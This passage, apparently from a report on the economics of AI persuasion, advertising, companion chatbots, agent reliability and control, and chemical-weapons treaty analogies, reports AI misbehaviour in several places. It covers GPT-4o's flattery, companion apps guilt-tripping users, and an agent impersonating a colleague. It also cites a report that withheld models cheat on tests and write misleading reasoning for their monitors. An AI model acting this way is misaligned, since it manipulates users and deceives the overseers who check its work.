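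*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

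AI was also better at raising money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person, and AI raised about 21 pence more. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so a charity or a shop has good reason to use AI instead.

These effects fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The fading is a bigger problem for a propagandist than for a salesman, who needs the effect to last only until the customer pays. A campaign can wait until just before an election, but it still has to reach many voters. If one voter in 20 had such a conversation and moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by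 only about 0.6 points.

Few people would choose to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot, but many more already talk to a general assistant. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. That reach attracts advertisers, but it would also make political manipulation dangerous if OpenAI, or someone with power over it, decided to bias ChatGPT's answers.

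The evidence on personalisation is less consistent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first reported their debate study in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). In the version published in 2025, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were far larger and used newer models, so the small effect they found is probably the better guide. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) also suggests that personalisation adds little. AI-written advertisements matched to people's personalities did about as well as human-written ones, while those based on general principles of persuasion won 59.1%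 of comparisons.

### What sellers gain

The largest field test of AI-written advertising took place on Facebook in early 2024. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the test, which randomly assigned about 35,000 American advertisers one of two AI tools for rewriting their ads. One tool imitated well-written examples. Meta, which owns Facebook, had trained the other on records of which ads people clicked. Over ten weeks, advertisers with the second tool got 6.7% more clicks per view.

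The test compared two AI tools, so it does not show how much better AI is than a human copywriter, and it measured clicks rather than purchases. The model was also very small by current standards. But Meta needed only a record of what had worked to make it more persuasive, not any special insight into psychology. The paper cites a forecast of $513 billion for worldwide spending on online advertising in 2025, so even small improvements are valuable.

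Sales conversations may depend more on what customers know about the seller. In a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers. A voice bot sold as much as proficient human staff when it did not disclose that it was a machine, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. The drop may be smaller now that people are used to talking to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

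Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot favours certain products. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue. They designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

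| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

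The label had no statistically significant effect on people's choices, so it offered little protection. Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective, presumably because the chatbot had to hold back. An honest advertiser could therefore do better than a secretive one, at least when selling cheap books.

The chatbot's persuasion also changed which book people chose without making them value it more. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and about a third kept it whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. Banning this kind of steering might cost the book trade as a whole very little, because one publisher's lost sale would usually be another's gain. The chatbot's owner would lose more, because sponsors pay for the steering.

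OpenAI has so far given up that income. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and it promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that they will be labelled, separate from the answers and unable to influence them. Separate systems select the advertisements and write the replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This arrangement is closer to the neutral chatbot in the table than to the persuasive ones.

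Even so, OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch. That is about 2% of the company's annualised revenue in October, or roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user. It is less clear whether the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had complained of poor results days before the announcement. OpenAI reported a 3x return for one online shop, but a seller chooses its best examples. OpenAI also wants to find "more native" ways for businesses to interact with customers in ChatGPT, and each step could make it harder to keep advertisements separate from answers.

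### Flattery and companionship

A company can also profit from persuading people to keep using its product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in small trials had seemed to like it.

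The episode is good evidence that immediate approval is a poor measure of what users want. It is weaker evidence that flattery is unprofitable, because OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could see its effect on subscriptions. Some people will evidently pay for a model that makes them feel good. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the older model's warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

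Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, depend on that demand. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Several often tried to make the user feel guilty or hinted that the user would miss something. In experiments, these replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but some of them also made people more inclined to leave the app for good. A company that tracked only session length would see the gain and miss the increased risk of losing users.

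Character.AI, one of the best-known AI companion companies, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which seems at first to show that manipulation is unprofitable. A wrongful-death suit in 2024 alleged that one of its chatbots drew a 14-year-old boy into a dependent, sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The company settled multiple lawsuits over harm to teenagers early in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Kentucky sued it in January, the first such case from a state according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

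Character.AI's accounts suggest a more mundane cause for its bankruptcy. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's court declaration relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). With about 20 million monthly users, that is roughly 50 cents of computing per user each month and at most 27 cents of revenue. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them.

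Social networks can profit from an extra hour of attention because serving it costs them very little. A chatbot has to compute every reply, so an extra hour is profitable only if it brings in more than the computing costs. Under a flat subscription, it brings in nothing until the customer renews. Advertising brings in money with every additional view, so it gives a company a much stronger reason to prolong conversations. Character.AI added advertisements in mid-2025, and in 2026 it cut its computing bill to about $7 million a month by using cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models. If those costs keep falling, a similar product could become profitable with the same harmful behavior.

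Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026 a bidder won its app and ongoing business at auction for $24.7 million in cash, over the objections of state regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The app's low price is consistent with the business's heavy losses and unresolved legal problems, but it cannot show how much of the lost value each caused.

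### Where the law draws the line

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI outright. The main test has three parts, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
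- The decision causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but does not require a deceptive technique. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

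Because the test requires significant harm, it does not cover most selling. A chatbot that secretly steers people towards sponsored books probably meets the first two parts of the test, but choosing the wrong book is not a significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. A companion that uses guilt to keep a distressed child from leaving is much more likely to be covered. Political persuasion is harder to fit under the test. A chatbot that overwhelms a voter with true claims does not deceive anyone, and it would be difficult to prove that one changed vote caused significant harm.

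Ordinary consumer law covers much of what Article 5 leaves out, because it prohibits sellers from misleading people even when no serious harm results. In the United States, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A seller may call its coffee the best in the world, since reasonable consumers don't take that literally, but may not invent a discount. The EU similarly bans misleading and aggressive practices, and specifically forbids paid promotion disguised as editorial content and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. The secretly sponsored chatbot is probably already illegal under EU law. But labeling the sponsorship might be enough to comply, and in the book experiment labels made little difference to what people chose.

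American states have applied the same kind of law to companion chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the Kentucky complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that, after Character.AI's bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general listed conditions for any buyer of the company. They include better age checks, limits on open-ended chats with minors, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The last condition is a conventional rule against deception. The limit on minors' chats goes further, because a chatbot can make a child dependent on it without lying.

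### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

Developers' own safety policies could cover the large-scale political risks that consumer law handles badly. In its first framework for catastrophic risks, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, ten days before the flattering update.

Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. The media researcher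 Courtney Radsch objected that the change ignored context, since persuasion can be far more dangerous for children or for people under authoritarian governments.

Later evidence partly supports each side. Changed opinions mostly revert within months, which supports OpenAI's view that the harm is seldom immediate and permanent. But an election result stands even if voters' opinions later revert, and AI has since beaten champion debaters. OpenAI's rules also deal mainly with what customers do, so they offer less protection if the company's own training makes a model manipulative, as happened with GPT-4o. In September 2025, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to OpenAI and added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its framework tracks.

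### What each limit would cost

A ban on deception would probably cost companies less than any other limit. Made-up facts did not make models more persuasive, and the openly sponsored chatbot sold more of its favoured books than the secretive one. Companies would have to pay for better fact-checking, and some telephone sellers might lose customers by admitting that they use a machine. But users cannot enforce the rule themselves. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

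Limiting covert personalisation would cost companies much more if the rule covered who sees an advertisement as well as how its argument is tailored. Tailoring an argument to someone's personality seems to add little, so companies could give it up without losing much revenue. Choosing the audience is worth far more. After Apple made apps ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8% of its revenue. A similar rule would affect ChatGPT less because it can match an advertisement to the current conversation. But it also uses past chats to choose advertisements where a user's settings allow, and having to ask first would reduce some of the income from doing so.

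Limiting political persuasion would sacrifice very little of AI's commercial value. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, projected $10.8 billion of spending across all media for the American elections of 2025 and 2026. That is about $5.4 billion a year, roughly 1% of worldwide spending on online advertising. OpenAI already keeps ads away from conversations about politics, health and mental health, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A filter on political persuasion would still annoy teachers and students who want a strong argument for an essay, and it would not stop anyone from training an open-weight model to produce it.

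OpenAI also shows no advertisements to users it believes are under 18. Limits on minors cost a company that sells AI companions more, but perhaps less than its user numbers suggest. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, as Fortune (2025) had reported it would. Users of about 2.1 million of its 21.6 million American accounts had said they were under 18, and the true share was probably higher because the company had not checked ages properly. The average user cost more in computing than they brought in, so losing a tenth of its users may even have saved the company money. The age checks could cost it more than losing the minors if they drive away adults who would have paid.

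Limiting the persuasion itself would cost far more than limiting lies about it. In the loss formula, the substitute for a persuasive sponsored answer might be the same answer with a label, or a neutral listing. In the book experiment, the persuasive answer raised sponsored choices above the 20% expected by chance. The labelled version preserved about 86% of that increase, and the neutral listing only 17%. A disclosure rule would therefore preserve most of the business and most of the steering. A rule that kept sponsors out of the answer would protect users much better, but would remove most of what a sponsor might pay for.

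Such a rule would hardly affect OpenAI's current revenue, because the company already follows it and earns most of its money elsewhere. A ban on training models to maximise clicks or time spent would be a much greater threat to Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. The 6.7% gain on Facebook came from training a model on records of clicks, and the ban would forbid this even if every advertisement were true and clearly labelled.

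## Whether controllable AI is worth more to its buyers

Advertisers may want AI that steers people, but a company that uses an agent to run its payroll wants it to do only that. If the agent also reorganises the staff database, however well, the company will value it less. Some restrictions could therefore add commercial value. If customers preferred a restricted product, it would preserve more than 100% of the value in the loss formula, making the loss negative.

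OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the standard example. OpenAI trained its earlier model, GPT-3, only to continue text, so it might answer a question with more questions. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank the model's own, then trained the model to produce the kind they ranked highly. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of the same size, raters chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. It made the models worse at some standard tests, such as translation, a side effect that researchers call an alignment tax, but OpenAI greatly reduced this by mixing in some of the original training text.

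### Errors over long jobs

Following instructions precisely matters more in a long job because there are more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent does each step correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. Then

chance of completing n steps without an error = p^n

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
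| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A difference of less than one percentage point in how reliably an agent completes each step can decide whether it is worth buying. Say a 100-step job is worth $100 if the agent gets every step right and costs $100 to clean up if it doesn't. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would lose its owner about $27 per job on average, while one that does so 99.9% of the time would earn about $81.

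Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but warn that it assumes constant, independent accuracy at each step and an agent that never corrects itself. In their experiments, they gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy fell as the task went on rather than staying constant, partly because seeing their own mistakes made the models more likely to make others. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this.

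Agents are also much more reliable at some jobs than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64. A company that learns which jobs its agent can do may therefore get far better reliability than the agent's average success rate.

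Error recovery changes the result even more. If e is the chance of an error at each step, and the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors in time, then

chance of completing n steps = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step jobs, or 61% if it repairs half its mistakes. If it repairs nine tenths of them, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. A payment to the wrong person or a deleted database is harder to repair. A limit on irreversible actions may therefore be worth paying for, because the agent or its owner can then fix more of its mistakes.

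In practice, agents often miss the chance to recover from a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the job failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply.

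These runs all failed, so they can't show how often agents recover, and an AI model annotated them. But they fit the conclusion of *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, that long jobs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. The survey also describes how agents on long jobs condense their history to save space, and may leave out a safety rule that hasn't come up for hours because it seems unnecessary.

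### Reliability has improved slowly

Better models do not automatically solve the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the tools fail. They scored consistency on each task as (2 × success rate − 1)², so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

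Accuracy improved a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and most of the remaining violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

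The study used one agent design for each set of tasks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are weaker than Fable 5. It is therefore better evidence that reliability can lag behind capability than of how reliable today's best agents are. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability a customer needs depends on how autonomously the agent works. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but it should not issue refunds unsupervised. Control is therefore worth most when agents work unattended, which is also where many of the proposed limits on agents would do the most commercial damage.

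### Why companies abandon agents

If buyers pay for control, they should be withdrawing AI agents that lack it, and survey evidence partly supports this. Sinch (2026), which sells customer-communication software, found that 74% of organisations had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing AI agent after launching it. The leading reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), made-up answers or damage to the brand (22%), and being unable to work out what went wrong (16%). These seem to be shares of everyone surveyed, so data exposure would account for about four in ten of the withdrawals.

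According to the trade publication CX Dive, the rate was even higher among companies with mature systems for governing AI, at 81%. Perhaps those companies notice more problems or use agents more ambitiously. A company may fix an agent and relaunch it after a rollback, so a rollback does not mean the company has given up.

In another survey, Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of organisations reported a failed project or a negative return. Jitterbit asked about returns whereas the previous survey asked about withdrawals, and both companies have products to sell. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* ranks uncertainty about whether the investment will pay off as the main reason companies fail to expand their use of agents. The research firm Gartner forecasts that projects will be scrapped because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk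 controls, according to Outlook Business' *Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Scrapped by 2027*. Gartner (2026) also surveyed 782 managers of computer infrastructure, and those with a successful project mostly credited fitting AI into existing work and getting executives' support. Lack of control is clearly a reason to withdraw an agent that talks to customers, but for agents in general it seems to be one problem among several.

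### High-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the reliability study, argue more broadly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that safety already strongly limits how quickly people adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for it.

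Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, pulled ahead, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators took that licence away, so the example supports markets less than it first appears to. They also offer social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and faced few consequences for the harm, because it is much harder to trace a teenager's distress to an algorithm than a crash to a car.

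Surveys from 2025 fit the idea that companies are cautious about giving agents important work. Fortune (2025) reported that 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Gartner (2025) found that 15% of managers of business software were considering, testing or using agents that need no human oversight. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these numbers are probably too low for late 2026. This caution is also weak evidence that companies want permanent limits on agents, because they may only be waiting for agents to become more reliable.

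### Insurers step back

Insurers, who lose money when they underestimate risk, have become cautious too. In January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick, the organisation that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced an exclusion for generative AI. Insurers can add it to general liability policies, which cover a business that injures someone or damages their property. LaPorte (2026) wrote in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all have approval. The legal blog Policyholder Pulse reports that another insurer, Berkley, has gone further, with "absolute" AI exclusions in policies for company directors and professional advice.

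This caution may come partly from the pattern of losses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. Suppose a company's agent causes $100,000 of minor damage a year and has a one in 500 chance each year of causing $100 million of damage to other people. The possible disaster accounts for two thirds of the expected annual loss, but the company could use the agent for decades without a disaster happening.

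The same example shows why customers may pay too little for control. The rare disaster costs society an average of $200,000 a year. If the company has only $10 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, the disaster costs its owners an average of $20,000 a year. They would refuse to pay $50,000 a year for a safeguard that prevented it entirely, even though the safeguard would be worth four times that to society.

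Insurance could correct some of this if insurers charged less for well-controlled agents. The standard exclusion doesn't reward control, because it removes cover for harm from generative AI in general, however tightly a company limits its agent. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Munich Re and several start-ups now sell separate AI liability policies, with limits of $2 million to $50 million. Their premiums could eventually depend on how well a company controls its agents. But even the largest of these policies would cover only half of the $100 million disaster.

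### Obedience and refusal

The evidence so far concerns agents that obey their owners, but most of the limits that governments and laboratories want would stop customers from getting something they asked for. Making a model more obedient can work against those limits. When people explicitly asked InstructGPT for toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions. A perfectly obedient model would help a criminal attack a hospital as well as it would help the hospital run its payroll.

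Customers benefit when a filter stops somebody else from building a weapon, but they get that protection whether or not they buy the filtered model. Each customer would therefore prefer an unfiltered model for themselves and filters for everyone else. Customers can also get angry about a limit that works against them, as the reaction to Fable 5's invisible safeguard showed.

How far customers' interests overlap with public safety depends on the capability:

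- No customer wants autonomous replication, so a developer that reliably prevents it is improving its product.
- Customers want agents to stay within the job, but they will choose how much freedom to allow by weighing their own losses, and may allow too much.
- A laboratory wants obedient AI researchers, but obedience does nothing to slow the research.
- With manipulation, the person who pays and the person who needs protection are often different, as with a sponsored chatbot.

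Market demand therefore helps more against loss of control than against misuse. It rewards developers for making models that don't exceed their instructions, but gives them no reason to refuse a paying customer's dangerous request except the fear of lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation.

### What buyers choose

In surveys, buyers say they care a great deal about control. The accounting firm KPMG found that 75% of business leaders ranked security, compliance and the ability to audit an agent as the most critical requirements, and 60% didn't let agents access sensitive data without human oversight. But respondents don't have to give up any capability to say they want control. Their purchases would be more informative in cases where the more capable product is less restricted.

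*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an answer. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had put agents to work and a survey of developers of 86 such systems. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly from the leading laboratories, and the engineers typically tried the most powerful models they could get and chose by results. The teams then added their own restrictions. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks, and only one let an agent explore freely, inside an isolated test environment.

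These teams bought capable AI and added controls without having to choose between the two. They set the limits themselves and could relax them at any time. A developer who built in a ten-step limit would give the same customers much less, because some of them need 50 steps. When the developers ranked their priorities, 38% put technical performance, including reliability, first, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

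Customers sometimes prefer the weaker product. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one behaved differently and broke their systems, in effect choosing predictability over intelligence. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off, which suggests that people also give up control when it gets in their way. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that requiring a person to approve every action will usually either lead that person to approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less safe product. They prefer monitoring, restricted permissions and reversible actions.

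Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which customers choose between two versions of the same model with different limits and prices. Fable and Mythos don't provide one, because they cost the same and most customers can't choose Mythos. Based on the available evidence, buyers will probably pay more for a model whose limits they can set themselves and less for one whose limits they can't remove, unless those fixed limits never affect their work.

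### Models too hard to control to sell

A lack of control can also prevent a sale altogether. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

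Mills describes two technical causes. First, training that rewards a model for passing tests also teaches it to cheat if cheating raises its score. Second, developers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors.

Better control would be worth a lot of money to a company that is withholding a model because it isn't safe to release. If the model would add $24 billion a year to the company's sales, each month of delay costs $2 billion, and research that made the model safe to release six months sooner would be worth up to $12 billion. The figure would be lower if customers kept buying the company's older models in the meantime, or if its rivals couldn't release their new models either.

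This is the strongest case that safety and revenue go together, but it depends on the companies' caution. Mills does not suggest that customers would refuse to buy these models. Some employees fear that executives will release them anyway for the profits, and a company that did so first might win customers from one that waited. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

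Making AI controllable also would not allow laboratories to release every model they withhold. Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model because people might misuse its hacking skills, and that risk would have been greater if the model had been perfectly obedient.

Withheld models can still be valuable to their owners. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and withheld models keep their strategic value in the race to build the next model. They also remain dangerous inside the company. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some people at the companies favour selling the models' output through products for science, mathematics and business, without giving customers the models. Claude Security already does this with Mythos's ability to find software flaws. This approach could recover part of the lost revenue,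 though the laboratory would still need to control the underlying model.

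## How the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts part of an industry

Governments have faced a similar problem in chemistry, where companies sell materials that an army could turn into weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but leaves the rest of the chemical industry largely alone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, found that nearly all the ingredients of these weapons are also used in products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints.

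### A ban on a purpose

The treaty text published by NTI, a security non-profit, defines toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". This is called the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, policing and protection against chemical weapons.

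Whether a chemical is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it, and the type and quantity are evidence of that intention. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may be testing gas masks, but that can't explain why a government would have 50 tonnes of it in artillery shells.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 of the treaty's 193 member states had declared that they held riot control agents, which are mostly tear gases. That year, at Ukraine's request, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, investigated an incident near the front line. According to OPCW (2025), two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench.

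Because the criterion doesn't depend on a list, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

### The three schedules

Because a ban on a purpose doesn't identify which of the world's chemical plants to inspect, the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much civilian industry needs them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* specifies that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical on no schedule is still illegal as a weapon, and companies can legally sell most listed chemicals.

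Schedule 1 contains weapons such as the nerve agent sarin, and ingredients one step away from them. These have little or no commercial use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or developing defences. The Office of Technology Assessment expected Schedule 1 to affect only a few drug companies, which make toxic cancer treatments.

Schedule 2 lists chemicals with low to moderate commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, a ballpoint pen ink solvent that is one chemical step from mustard gas. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in enormous quantities, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

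The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, meaning most carbon compounds other than pure hydrocarbons and explosives. Many of these chemicals are fairly harmless, but a plant that can make them may be able to make chemical weapons too. Plants must declare production above 200 tonnes a year, or above 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons.

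| Group | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Sites open to inspection, 2024 | Inspections, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g in a research laboratory | 100 g in a research laboratory | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

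### Following thiodiglycol

Suppose a factory makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells five tonnes of it to an ink company. Both must declare the chemical, because the Schedule 2 rules cover companies that process or consume a chemical as well as those that make it. A plastics company that only buys phosgene declares nothing, because the Schedule 3 rules cover only production and trade. The factory and the ink company each tell their government how much they handled last year and expect to handle next year, and the government passes this on to the OPCW. In Britain, the office that collects these reports deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UKNA's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

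*Thresholds*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), gives an inspection threshold of ten tonnes for chemicals of this type, and only the factory is above it. The OPCW can inspect the factory up to twice a year, at 48 hours' notice and for up to 96 hours each time. The inspectors examine the equipment, audit the records and may take samples. They check whether the quantities are consistent with the factory's declared business and whether any thiodiglycol is missing.

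The factory can protect its trade secrets during the visit, for example by covering sensitive equipment. If it uses a secret catalyst, it can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product instead of the mixture in between.

The factory may sell thiodiglycol to customers in any member state, but since 2000 the treaty has barred sales to the few countries outside it, such as North Korea and Egypt. Phosgene can still go to those countries if their governments certify that it will be used peacefully. Trade among members is large, and for 2023 they declared transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

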